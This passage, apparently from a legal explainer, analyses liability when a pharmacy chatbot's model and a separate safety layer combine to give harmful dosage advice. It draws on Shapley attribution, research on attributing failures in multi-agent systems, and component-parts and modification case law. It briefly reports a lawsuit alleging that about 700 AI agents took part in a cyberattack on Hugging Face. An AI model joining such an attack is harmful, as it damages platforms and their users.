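An investigator can also use replays to measure how often each combination of parts produces a harmful answer. In the invented example below, the investigator puts the same dosage questions to four combinations, 1,000 times each. The reference model is one that experts accept as a reasonable standard.

| Harmful answers per 1,000 | Without the layer | With the layer |
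|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 18 | 60 |
| The provider's model | 20 | 65 |

The pharmacy's product, which uses the provider's model with the layer, gives 65 harmful answers, 47 more than the reference model alone. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides this excess among the parts by adding them in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution.

- If the investigator swaps in the provider's model first, the rate rises from 18 to 20, so the model adds 2. The layer then raises it to 65, adding 45.
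- If the layer comes first, the rate rises from 18 to 60, so the layer adds 42. The provider's model then adds 5.

The model's share of the harm is (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 and the layer's is (45 + 42) / 2 = 43.5, for a total of 47. Each share is the average over the two orders in which the model and the layer can be added. The order matters because the provider's model does slightly more damage with the layer (5) than without it (2).

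With 1,000 replays of each combination, chance could easily move either of these shares by about 12. The model's share of 3.5 could therefore be zero, while the layer's share is clearly positive.

The rates also don't show what happened to a particular customer. The provider's model alone gives 20 harmful answers, and the layer raises the number to 65. The layer must have spoiled at least 45 safe drafts, and it spoiled more if it corrected any of the original 20. So at least 45 of the 65 harmful answers, or 69%, came from safe drafts. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, and a court that accepts statistical evidence might find 69% enough. But this customer's answer could still be one of those in which the draft was already harmful, and the stored draft would show whether it was.

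A causal share is not the same as a share of legal blame. The layer's share of 43.5 doesn't show whether the vendor's detector was poor or the developer chose a setting that the vendor had advised against. It covers only wrong dosage answers and leaves out any overdoses the layer may have prevented. It is also based on a comparison with no layer at all, whereas a design defect claim requires a comparison with a reasonable alternative. If the best available layer would have given 50 harmful answers with the same model, choosing it would have avoided only 15 of the 65. The calculation omits the pharmacy, which may have ignored earlier complaints.

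### When removing one part is not enough

Suppose the draft says eight tablets are safe for every adult, omitting the lower limit for people with liver disease. The layer then adds a sentence saying that this dose is safe for them too. Without the layer, the customer would still read that eight tablets are safe for every adult. If the draft had been correct, the layer would have deleted the lower limit and added the same false sentence. Either error is enough to cause the injury, so a test that changes one part at a time would suggest that neither caused it.

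American courts generally make an exception to the but-for test in such cases. In the classic example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, and the law treats each fire as a cause.

Case C looks similar but is easier to resolve. The model's draft, with its figure of twelve tablets, would probably have caused a different injury, but the customer never saw it. The customer relied on the layer's sentence, so the layer's error caused the actual injury. An investigator needs both the draft and the layer's version to establish this.

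In Case D, changing either the model's wording or the layer's rule would have preserved the liver limit, which makes it the opposite of the example with two sufficient errors. Shah explains why single tests mislead here. If the investigator changes one part and leaves the other as it was, each part seems fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the harm. If the investigator tests each part alongside a harmless substitute for the other, neither seems to matter.

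The Shapley value assigns half to each part in case D. Shah tested the method on a simulated system in which a failure required errors at two of three steps. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and almost nothing to the third, close to the correct answer. But the method also assigns half to each error when either of two errors alone would have caused the failure. An expert who reports only "50% each" therefore leaves out whether fixing one part would have prevented the injury, which the results for all four combinations would show.

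*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general problem of AI supply chains. Their parts are not separated clearly enough for someone to isolate a failure, and different inputs can lead to the same output. Cases A and D show this on a small scale. In case D, someone also decided to use this model with this rule, probably the application developer, who is not included as a component in any of the replays.

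### How well do automated methods find the cause?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar question for systems in which several AI agents work together. It collects 184 failures from 127 such systems, and is the older collection that Chen and colleagues later reviewed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They looked for an error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest if there were several. The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could identify the same agents and steps. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when given the whole log at once, but found the right step only 14.2% of the time, even when given the log one step at a time.

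Newer methods do better. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the internal activity of a language model as it reads a log. On the older collection, the network found the right step in 45.4% of failures from automatically assembled systems and 33.3% from a hand-built one. On two of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, it found the right step in 35.7% and 27.0% of failures. It reached 91.4% on another collection, but only after training on other failures from that collection. A layer vendor might get similar results for its own product if it had many labelled failures.

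The pharmacy's question is simpler in one respect, because its product has only a few parts, while an agent's log can run to more than a hundred steps. Finding the layer that caused the harm is therefore more like finding the agent at fault than finding the step at fault. But none of these studies tested a safety layer from a separate vendor.

All these scores depend on the experts' labels, and experts disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 logs. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the system should have approached the task. The paper argues that several answers can be valid at once.

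The labelling rules also differ, and in case B the difference decides who is blamed. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, which is the model's wrong dose. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed, which would put the blame on the safety layer. The two groups could therefore agree on every fact and still name different companies. Choosing between their rules resembles the legal question of what each company had undertaken to do.

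Labels can also be biased towards the last component. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, was correct in 67% to 96% of cases on some test sets. In most of those failures the agent gave up, and the labelling rule placed the error at the end. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and for confirmed failures the last-step rule did little better than chance. A safety layer is often the last component to handle an answer, so an investigator who assumes the last step is at fault would blame it too often.

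Canale and Soulis score each diagnosis by whether its correction works, which avoids the need for labels. They tested 13 recent models on 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, though its lead over the other models could be due to chance. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When one model diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time, so a single automated diagnosis would be weak evidence in court.

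Another approach is to measure each agent's influence on the final answer. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing one agent's output as much as possible and measuring how much the final answer changes. In 30 test systems, its top-ranked agent matched a reference method's choice 76.1% of the time. But a high score doesn't establish fault, because a layer that rewrites every answer in a friendlier tone could score highly without causing any harm. A layer that deletes a single number might get a very low score even if the deletion caused the harm.

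Automated methods are more useful for analyzing many failures together than for explaining a single one. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was often wrong about single cases, but all three methods of using it to read the logs correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. A layer vendor could use such a result to decide which rule to repair first, even without knowing which company caused a particular customer's injury.

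## Is the model provider liable as the maker of a component?

A customer who traces an error to the model, or to how the model and the safety layer fit together, may want to sue the model provider. The provider will probably argue that it only sold a part and that somebody else built the product. Makers of presses, pumps and truck seats have made this argument in American courts for decades. Under the component parts doctrine, those courts usually protect the seller of a part that was not itself defective.

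### The rule and the reasons for it

The American Law Institute set out the doctrine in section 5 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The section makes the commercial seller of a component liable for harm from the finished product on either of two grounds:

- **Defect.** The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- **Participation.** The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

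Justice Drowota (2001) reprints the section and the Institute's official comments in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al*. In comment a, the Institute defends the section by arguing that it would be "unjust and inefficient" to hold the seller of a sound component liable because another business used it in a way that made the product defective. The seller would have to examine a product it had no role in developing, and learn enough to review the decisions of the business already responsible for it. A model provider would need experts in each customer's field, such as a pharmacist for one application and a securities lawyer for another.

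Under comment e, a seller can participate by designing a component specifically for the product, or by helping to change the product so that it can accept the component, at the invitation of the product's maker. It can also participate by playing a substantial role in deciding which component suits the product best. Designing a component to the buyer's specifications is not enough by itself, and neither is providing technical services or advice about the component.

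### Davis v. Komatsu: a press and a disabled light curtain

Drowota's case began at a Sharp microwave oven factory in Memphis. Sharp bought six presses from Komatsu for a new production line, and another supplier, Orii, drew the layout to Sharp's specifications. The presses stamped metal sheets, and robots moved the sheets from one press to the next.

Each press had a light curtain, a safety device that sends infrared light between two posts and stops the line if anything breaks the beam. Komatsu supplied such guards only when a customer asked for them. Sharp bought and installed these itself, according to Judge McCalla's 1999 trial court decision in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corp*. But the layout put an unloading robot inside the area protected by the last press's curtain, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off.

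On 22 September 1996 McArthur Davis, a 25-year-old worker, stopped the line because scrap metal was deforming the parts. A technician removed a piece of scrap and went back to the main control panel. Davis thought the technician was taking a faulty part to quality control. He reached between the posts of the disabled light curtain to remove another piece of scrap, and the technician restarted the line. An alarm sounded, but Davis said he did not hear it. The press crushed his hand, and he lost three fingers and half of his thumb.

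Davis sued Orii and Komatsu, and settled with Orii. McCalla ruled for Komatsu without a trial. Davis's own expert had criticised the line, which Komatsu had not designed, but doubted that anyone could criticise the press as it left the factory. Komatsu's failure to supply a guard had not caused the injury, since Sharp had fitted one and the accident happened anyway. McCalla also found that switching the curtain off without telling Davis was a superseding cause. This is a later act so unforeseeable that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

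The federal appeal court agreed that Komatsu had given enough warning. The rest of the case depended on Tennessee law, and no Tennessee state court had yet discussed the component parts doctrine. The federal court therefore sent the state's highest court a certified question, which is a formal request to say what state law is. It asked whether Tennessee had a component parts doctrine and, if so, what its exact scope was.

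In April 2001 the Supreme Court of Tennessee answered that it did, and adopted section 5 with comment e as the guide to the doctrine's limits. Drowota found that every court to face the question had accepted the doctrine. He relied for the participation ground on a Tennessee statute that protects a manufacturer when an unforeseeable later change makes its safe product dangerous. A seller who helps to integrate its own component can foresee the change, so it lacks that protection. The court did not decide whether Komatsu should win on the facts, because the federal court had not asked it to.

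The factory line resembles the pharmacy's product. The press did the main work, as the model does, and a separate device, the light curtain, was supposed to make it safer. The companies that arranged the line made the light curtain ineffective. Davis did not sue the light curtain's maker, and suits against such makers matter more for the layer vendor than for the model provider.

### How much help is participation?

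In 2004, a Texas appeal court considered the limits of participation in *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*. Justice Carter describes an accident at an Alcoa aluminium plant, where a machine wound scrap metal onto a spool. Toshiba had made the inverter, which controlled the motor's speed. Alcoa or its contractor had designed the control panel and wired it to the inverter.

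The panel used one switch for both speeds. The inverter ran slowly when the circuit was closed and fast when it was open, so if a worn switch failed to close, the machine started fast even though the worker had selected slow. This had happened ten to twelve times before September 1998, when it happened again and startled Shannon Henry. He backed away, caught his trousers in hydraulic lines and fell. A jury awarded Henry and his wife $430,610.

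The Henrys argued that Toshiba had taken part in the integration by supplying a 46-page manual with wiring diagrams and a telephone number for questions. Carter rejected this argument and reversed the verdict. The manual showed how to connect switches to the inverter but not how to design a panel, and the Henrys' own expert agreed that Alcoa could have built a panel that would have prevented the accident. Toshiba sold the same inverter for fans, conveyors, water pumps and rock crushers, and Carter noted that a safety feature required for one use may be unnecessary or wrong for another.

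Developers can easily make a similar wiring mistake in software. AWS's layer returns an empty result when an answer needs no change. If an application treated a failed connection to the layer as an empty result, it would send out unchecked answers whenever the layer was down. The model provider would then be in Toshiba's position, because its model would have worked as designed and the developer would have chosen how to interpret a missing signal.

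A supplier that chooses the parts is more likely to be liable. *Product Liability* (Fischer, 2002), a commentary on component suppliers, gives the example of a Rhode Island case in which a conveyor belt caught a worker's arm. The contractor told Colmar, the supplier, the length, width, speed and type of motor it wanted. Colmar worked out which parts the conveyor needed, then obtained and supplied them. The appeal court held that a jury could find substantial participation by Colmar, but it cleared the maker of the pulley where the accident happened.

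Fischer thinks the decision on Colmar is hard to justify if, as Colmar said, only the contractor could fit a guard to the pulley on site. A supplier may have helped with the design but had no power to prevent the accident.

### Applying the two grounds to the pharmacy

The table applies section 5 to the five versions of the pharmacy case, assuming that a court treats the model as a product.

| Case | Is the model defective in itself? | Could participation make the provider liable? |
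|---|---|---|
| A. The layer misreads a correct draft | No, on this answer | Probably not, because the layer's own fault makes the product defective |
| B. A wrong draft passes unchanged | Possibly | Seldom needed, because the claim rests on the model's error |
| C. The layer replaces a wrong dose with a new error | Possibly, but the customer never saw the model's figure | Probably not, for the same reason as in A |
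| D. Model and layer are each sound, but the edited text misleads | No | Yes, if the provider substantially helped to fit the model into the assistant |
| E. The layer is off and a wrong draft gets through | Possibly | Perhaps, if the provider helped to design an assistant that ran without the layer |

Case D is the one the participation ground is meant to cover. The liver limit disappears because of how the layer's rule interacts with the model's sentence, just as Davis was injured because of how the robot and the light curtain were positioned.

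The provider's liability in Case C is not clear-cut. If the layer rewrites only drafts it flags as wrong, the model's error triggered the rewrite and is a but-for cause of the injury. The provider would argue that its own error created the risk of a customer taking twelve tablets, and that this never happened.

Case E looks most like Davis's accident, since the safety device was off in both. But a press is working properly when it closes on whatever lies beneath it, whereas a model that recommends twelve tablets to any adult has something wrong with it. The provider may also find it harder to argue that the disabled layer was a superseding cause. Google Cloud itself recommends starting Model Armor in "inspect only" mode, so a provider can easily foresee that some customers' layers will not block anything.

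California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), requires the claimant to prove that one of the two grounds applies. Under the notes to the instruction, however, the doctrine does not protect a supplier whose item has not become part of a different product and itself causes injury when used as the supplier intended. In case B the customer reads exactly what the model wrote, so a claimant could argue that the model was the finished product and the website little more than its packaging. The provider would point to the developer's instructions, documents and layer as evidence that the model had become part of a different product.

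### When is a general-purpose model defective in itself?

A wrong dose shows that the model made an error, but not that it has a defect. The claimant still has to fit the error into one of the three kinds of defect, and none of them suits a language model very well.

A damaged copy of the model, or a fault in the software that runs it, could be a manufacturing defect. An ordinary wrong answer is harder to call a departure from the intended design, because the provider never wrote a specification of what the model should say about paracetamol. Ramakrishnan explains that training is an automated search in which the developer discovers the model's weights instead of designing them.

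For a design defect, the claimant usually has to point to a reasonable alternative. The reference model in the earlier replay example would be a poor choice, since it did about as badly as the provider's model. If another model of similar price and usefulness gave 5 harmful answers per 1,000 instead of 20, chance would not be a good explanation for the difference. The court would then have to ask whether the provider could have achieved the same result, and how much doing so would have impaired the model's other uses.

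California's version of this test is easier for claimants. In the jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reprints, the claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost.

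The number of uses a component has also matters. Fischer describes a case in which a court held the maker of a swimming pool liner liable because the liner had no depth markers. The liner had only one use, and for that use it lacked something every buyer needed. A provider that sells a model specifically for medicine advice would be in a similar position if the model left out liver limits. A general-purpose model is more like Teflon. Courts have repeatedly excused Teflon's manufacturer from studying its safety in medical implants. The company had developed Teflon for industry and sold very little of it to implant makers. Fischer argues that it might have stopped selling to them if it had had to pay for the research.

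This comparison helps model providers less as medical use grows. A company that advertises its model to hospitals and pharmacies can't easily claim that medical use is a small part of its business.

A component with many uses can also be dangerous in most of them. In another of Fischer's cases, an air valve could start machinery after a worker had switched it off, because pressure remained in the lines. A federal trial court held that a jury could decide whether the valve's maker should have warned the companies that built it into machines. The maker knew its valve best, and one warning could serve every buyer. A model's tendency to state wrong numbers confidently would be a similar hazard, since it matters as much in a bank as in a pharmacy.

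A provider's duty to warn probably covers such general hazards. Carter held that a component seller must warn of the component's own risks, but need not warn a knowledgeable buyer about dangers that arise only from the buyer's design. Under that rule, the model provider would have to warn that its model sometimes gets doses wrong, but not that a particular overdose rule might delete the correction. Courts do not apply this distinction consistently. Fischer cites a case in which the maker of a multi-purpose push button could be liable for not warning a buyer that metal dust from the buyer's machine might make the button stick.

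### Prompts, tuning and recommended layers

Fischer expected few courts to hold suppliers liable for taking part in the design of the finished product, because suppliers seldom do. Model providers may do so more often when they help large customers, and the examples in comment e suggest what kind of help would make them liable.

Many developers get only published guides, sample code and a support service from the model provider. These resemble Toshiba's manual and telephone line, even if the guide explains how to write prompts (the instructions an application sends to the model with each question). Answering a developer's question about how to word a prompt would normally count as technical advice.

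The position changes if the provider's engineers help write the pharmacy assistant's prompts. Suppose they tell the model to keep its answers short and to put every exception in the same sentence as the overdose warning. The layer deletes overdose sentences, so this format causes the loss in case D. The engineers have helped shape how the two parts fit together. If they had only suggested a friendlier greeting, they would have taken part in the design, but their contribution would not have led to the injury.

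Tuning, or training a model further for a particular purpose, could be treated either way. If a developer uploads its own examples to an automated service and gets back an adjusted model, the provider seems to be working to a buyer's specification. But if the pharmacy's developer asks the provider to create a model for this assistant, and the provider chooses the examples and the tests, the request matches comment e's case of a component designed for one product.

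According to Fischer, courts hold a component maker liable for building a part to the buyer's specification if it knows that the buyer's design is excessively dangerous. A provider whose engineers had seen the layer delete liver limits during testing could not rely on the customer's instructions as a defense.

In Colmar's case, recommending a layer raises the question of whether the provider participated in choosing the components. A provider that learns what the pharmacy needs and then selects both the model and the layer has played a substantial role in that choice. A web page that lists a dozen compatible layers is much weaker evidence of participation.

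Some companies sell both the model and the safety layer. Fischer cites a case in which the supplier of all the parts for a cattle feeder could be liable for leaving out a cover, although it did not assemble the feeder. A pharmacy customer might cite this decision against Google if the assistant combined Gemini with Model Armor. Google could reply that its own customers configure Model Armor and write the code that acts on its results.

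### The component claim against Google in Garcia

The best-known ruling on a language model as a component came from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its two founders and Google.

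Google had not published the app, but Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had developed language models as Google engineers and that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google". The founders left Google in November 2021 to start their company. In May 2023 Google began supplying it with cloud services and specialised chips. In August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and hired the founders back.

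Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and that the complaint identified no Google component in the app and no substantial role in integrating one (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025, *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*). On 21 May 2025 the court let the component claim proceed, relying on allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and infrastructure that the app needed to operate. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the court's view that this "considerable level of involvement" supported Garcia's theory of substantial participation.

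The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before the evidence is tested. In deciding such a motion, a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible claim. The court therefore did not find that Google had built any part of Character.AI. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

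Ramakrishnan reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and four related ones. No court will now decide in this case which account was right. The ruling remains one trial court's view of unproven allegations, and other courts need not follow it.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* raises the concern that the court's reasoning could impose strict liability on any company that offers a model for others to build on. Providers might then stop letting outside developers use their models. Garcia alleged much more than ordinary API access, since few developers have a provider that invented their product's model and later hired their founders. But the court also counted Google's cloud infrastructure as part of its involvement, and every customer of a hosted model depends on the provider's computers. A later court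 would have to decide whether infrastructure alone is enough involvement to make a provider liable, though under comment e it probably isn't.

The court treated the app as a product only for defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for the ideas or expressions in it. A claim about the layer's deletion rule is more like a design-defect claim than a claim about the model's wrong sentence is. Whether chatbot output is speech is a separate dispute.

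No later ruling appears to have applied the component parts doctrine to a language model. Most of the pending suits that Ramakrishnan lists are against OpenAI over ChatGPT. OpenAI supplies both the model and the app, so the courts in those suits don't need to decide whether it only made a component.

A case that California brought in November 2026 doesn't answer this question either, because it concerns OpenAI's own experiments, in which nobody had bought a component or built it into a product. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The case concerns a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*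 (2026). The state relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation.

### A part that never leaves the factory

The component cases concern objects that a manufacturer sells and hands over. Tennessee's statute makes liability depend on whether a product was defective when it left the manufacturer's control, a test that is easy to apply to a press. But a hosted model stays on the provider's servers. Ramakrishnan describes this kind of release as continuous, because the developer keeps running the model, updates it from time to time, and may monitor how people use it.

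One of the reasons in comment a is weaker for a model provider. Komatsu would have had to send an engineer to Memphis to learn about the disabled light curtain. The model provider receives every question along with the developer's instructions, so it could detect that an application gives advice on medicines. It can also correct an error for all its customers at once, while Komatsu could not change a press it had already sold.

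But in cases A and D, the provider's records would show a correct answer and no sign of what the layer did next. Courts have also refused to hold a supplier responsible just because it could have foreseen a problem. McCalla quotes a Hawaii court's reasoning that such a duty would force a supplier to second-guess the manufacturer whenever any of its own employees heard of a possible fault. Having to read every customer's traffic for signs of a badly designed product would be a similar but much larger burden.

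The objection is more persuasive when the provider changes the model. Suppose the pharmacy's developer tested the assistant in March, when the model put the liver limit in its own sentence and the layer kept it. In June the provider installs a new version that puts the limit in the overdose warning, and the layer begins to delete it. The update turns a working product into case D, although the provider knew nothing about the layer and had no part in designing the assistant. Both versions of the model give correct advice, so neither is clearly defective.

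Section 5 has no obvious answer for a model that changes after the developer has tested it, because a press does not change its behaviour after the factory has tested it. Making the provider liable for every bad interaction between the model and a safety layer would go too far, since it can't test each new version with every customer's layer. But it can tell customers that a new version is coming and keep the old one available while they test, so that the developer can rerun its own dosage questions. If the provider changed the model without notice, a claim for failure to warn would fit the facts better than a claim that it helped to design the assistant.

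### Factors instead of a single test

Some courts and scholars prefer to weigh several factors. Fischer recommends an approach from *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978), in which a garbage truck without a reversing alarm backed into a man. Ford had made the chassis, and another company had turned it into a garbage truck. The court asked at what stage the trade usually installed these alarms, at what stage installation was most practical, and which company knew more about the problem. It cleared Ford, which sold the same chassis for vehicles that needed no alarm.

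*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, draws on the law of components and raw materials to propose five factors for AI:

- the relative expertise of the companies involved
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which the business uses the system
- whether the supplier should foresee particular uses and risks
- how far each company took part in the outcome that caused the harm

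In case D, most of these factors favour the model provider. The missing safeguard was a test of whether the layer preserved liver limits, and the developer was best placed to run it because it had access to the model, the layer and the pharmacy's requirements. In case B, the factors are mixed. The provider knows more about how its model goes wrong and can easily foresee questions about a common painkiller, but the pharmacy knows more about medicines and could check the few dozen doses that customers ask about most.

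The main departure from the older cases is foreseeability, which the Hawaii court thought irrelevant for a sound component. Giving it weight would expose model providers to more claims, because people use general-purpose models for almost everything and a provider can foresee a very wide range of harms. The five factors also have no fixed weights, so a provider could struggle to predict how a court would rule when it sets its prices or decides which customers to accept.

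### Negligence and the malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence. A negligence claim does not depend on whether software is a product, and it can cover harm from a model the developer never sold, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The jury also considers what the company did. A provider may have tested too little or ignored reports of wrong doses, and neither failure is easy to describe as a design choice. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence can account for a model's benefits to people other than its users, which stricter rules might suppress.

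The customer would find it hard to prove carelessness inside a company whose methods are largely secret. Independent experts are scarce, and many have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a claimant who shows that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find for the provider. A stronger version would require the provider to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

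Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction. The first covers behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as encouraging a suicide. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation, and it fits the pharmacy case better. Telling every adult to take twelve tablets would probably meet the second definition, so the customer in case E could reach a jury with little evidence beyond the stored draft.

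The proposal helps less in cases A and D, where the assistant as a whole failed but the model wrote a correct answer. If a court looked only at the delivered answer, the customer might meet the first requirement of a claim against a model provider that had done nothing wrong. The court would need the model's draft to apply the doctrine to each company's own output.

Existing case law may also block a negligence claim against the provider. Carter rejected the Henrys' negligence claim as well, reasoning that a claim about a product requires a defect for which the defendant is responsible. Ramakrishnan cites a similar California decision, which held that General Motors could not have designed a vehicle negligently if the design was not defective. A court that followed these cases might dismiss the claim once it found that the model was not defective. But Carter noted that this reasoning holds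 only if there was no other negligent conduct. An unannounced update, or a failure to act on earlier reports of wrong doses, could be such conduct.

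## Does a later modification free the model provider?

A model provider may also raise the defence of substantial modification. Under this defence, a manufacturer that sold a safe product is not liable when a later change makes it dangerous and causes an injury. Unlike the component parts doctrine, the defence concerns a change to the seller's own product. The provider would argue that its model wrote a good answer and the safety layer spoiled it.

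American states disagree about whether the "substantial modification" defence still protects a manufacturer that could have foreseen the change. New York law is unusually favourable to manufacturers on this point, although its courts have added exceptions since 1980. The EU uses the same phrase for a different test.

### New York's rule and its exceptions

Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) recounts the leading case, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*. An employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine later seriously injured an operator's hand. The manufacturer "knew precisely what its customer was doing to the safety gate". The operator won at trial, but the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, dismissed the strict liability and negligence claims. It held that a manufacturer must design a product that is safe when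 sold, but need not design one that nobody can abuse. If a buyer destroys a key safety feature, the manufacturer is not responsible, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), the same court limited the rule. A manufacturer had sold a forklift with a detachable overhead guard. There was evidence that it had deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard, so a jury could decide whether the design was reasonably safe. Detaching a removable guard differed from cutting a 6-by-14-inch hole in a fixed gate.

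Another exception came from an accident in 1993. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999), an article named after the case, describes how 17-year-old Luis Liriano lost a hand and part of his forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder a week into the job. Hobart had sold the grinder some thirty years earlier with a guard held on by three rivets, and the supermarket had removed the guard a few weeks before the accident. The grinder had no label warning against using it without the guard, though Hobart had put such labels on new grinders since 1962 and had learned that other buyers were removing their guards.

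In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about a modification even when that modification frees it from liability for the design. The reasons for not requiring a company to design against every later change are weaker when it only has to give a warning. The trial court had dismissed Liriano's design claim, and the jury in the original trial had put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the supermarket.

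Later decisions show the limits of this duty. In *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc* (1999), an intermediate New York court did not extend it to the maker of a gravel washer because no evidence showed that the maker knew of the modification or of any similar one. In *Pichardo v C.S. Brown Co., Inc* (2006), a repair firm had reassembled a snowblower incorrectly. The court cleared the manufacturer because the manual warned against that very repair and nothing suggested that the firm's employees had looked at the manual.

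In *Hoover*, 16-year-old Jessica Bowers was helping her stepfather dig holes for a fence with a borrowed machine when its rotating shaft caught her jacket. She lost her right arm above the elbow. A plastic shield had once covered the place where the jacket caught, but it had worn out and broken from repeatedly hitting the ground. The machine's owner removed it after about four years and did not replace it, though a new one would have cost $40.

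One of the manufacturer's engineers knew that the shield sometimes hit the ground, but none of them had tested whether it could survive this. Abdus-Salaam held that the defendants had to show that the machine was safe when sold before they could argue that a later change had made it dangerous and caused the injury. Unlike the employer in *Robinson*, who had disabled a working gate, the owner had not disabled a working shield. A jury could find that the shield was badly designed and that a replacement would have broken too.

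The jury awarded $8.8 million. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to the companies that designed, made and sold the machine, and 30% to the owner. The dissenting judge thought that the owner was plainly more to blame and that the jury had looked for the defendants with the most money. A model provider in a dispute alongside a small layer vendor would worry that a jury would do the same.

### States where foreseeability matters

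New Jersey takes a different approach. Justice Handler (1984) applied it to a metal-casting machine in *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp*. As sold, the machine had no safety gate, and a worker pressed a button to start each cycle. Manuel Soler's employer added a trip wire that started each cycle automatically and a gate that was supposed to cut the power when open. When Soler reached in to free a jammed piece, the machine restarted and closed on his hand.

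The trial judge dismissed the case because the employer had turned the machine into "an entirely different functional machine". The Supreme Court of New Jersey sent it back for a new trial. Justice Handler agreed that a jury could find the change substantial, meaning that it altered both how the machine worked and how dangerous it was. But the manufacturer could still be liable if the original lack of a gate with a power cut-off had contributed to the accident, or if the change was foreseeable and the manufacturer could have prevented or reduced its danger. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction, a change can be reasonably foreseeable even if the manufacturer did not foresee it.

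In most states, a reasonably foreseeable alteration does not excuse the manufacturer, according to a treatise Chief Judge Fry quotes in *Chairez v. James Hamilton Constr. Co.* (2009). New Mexico adopted the same rule in that case. Someone had added a step to a rock-crushing plant to make it easier to reach, and had cut away the metal shield over a nearby flywheel. The flywheel broke a worker's leg, and he later died from a blood clot. The manufacturer argued that nobody could have foreseen the removal of the shield. Fry replied that the step had also played a part, and that a manufacturer might well expect users to add one because rocks jammed so often, so the question had to go to a jury.

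The American Law Institute's two Restatements leave room for both approaches. Section 402A of the second Restatement excludes products that have substantially changed, but in a comment that Fry quotes, the Institute took no position on products that the seller expects someone else to process further. A draft answer sent to a safety layer is such a product. Under the third Restatement, courts no longer treat modification as a separate issue but consider it when deciding whether the product was defective, what caused the injury and whether the claimant was at fault.

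### How well does the comparison fit?

The employer in *Robinson* cut into the machine itself, whereas an external safety layer leaves the model unchanged and edits only its answers. If the product is the model, nobody has modified it, but if each answer is a product, the layer modifies one with every edit.

A court that chose the first view would not necessarily hold the provider liable, because the customer would still have to prove a defect in the model. The second view fits the facts better, since the customer reads the answer and never deals with the model directly. It also sets a clear moment for judging the product's safety, when the draft leaves the provider's server, and New York's test depends on having such a moment.

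Cases about raw materials are a closer comparison than cases about machines. Handler cites a decision about suppliers who had sold lead as ingots. The contamination also came as airborne particles and fine metal, but the lead was dangerous in every form, and the court thought the change unimportant. Similarly, a safety layer that tidies the wording of an answer but leaves a wrong dose in it has not changed what makes the answer dangerous.

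A safety layer can remove protection, as the buyers in *Robinson* and *Liriano* did, even though a business installs it to add some. In case A, the layer deleted the draft's lower limit for people with cirrhosis. For this customer, the effect was like that of the hole in the gate in *Robinson*. The vendor did not intend it, but New York's defence also covers mistakes, as the botched snowblower repair shows. Adding a safeguard also does not transfer all responsibility to whoever adds it. Soler's employer fitted a gate that the manufacturer had left out, and the manufacturer still had to face a new trial.

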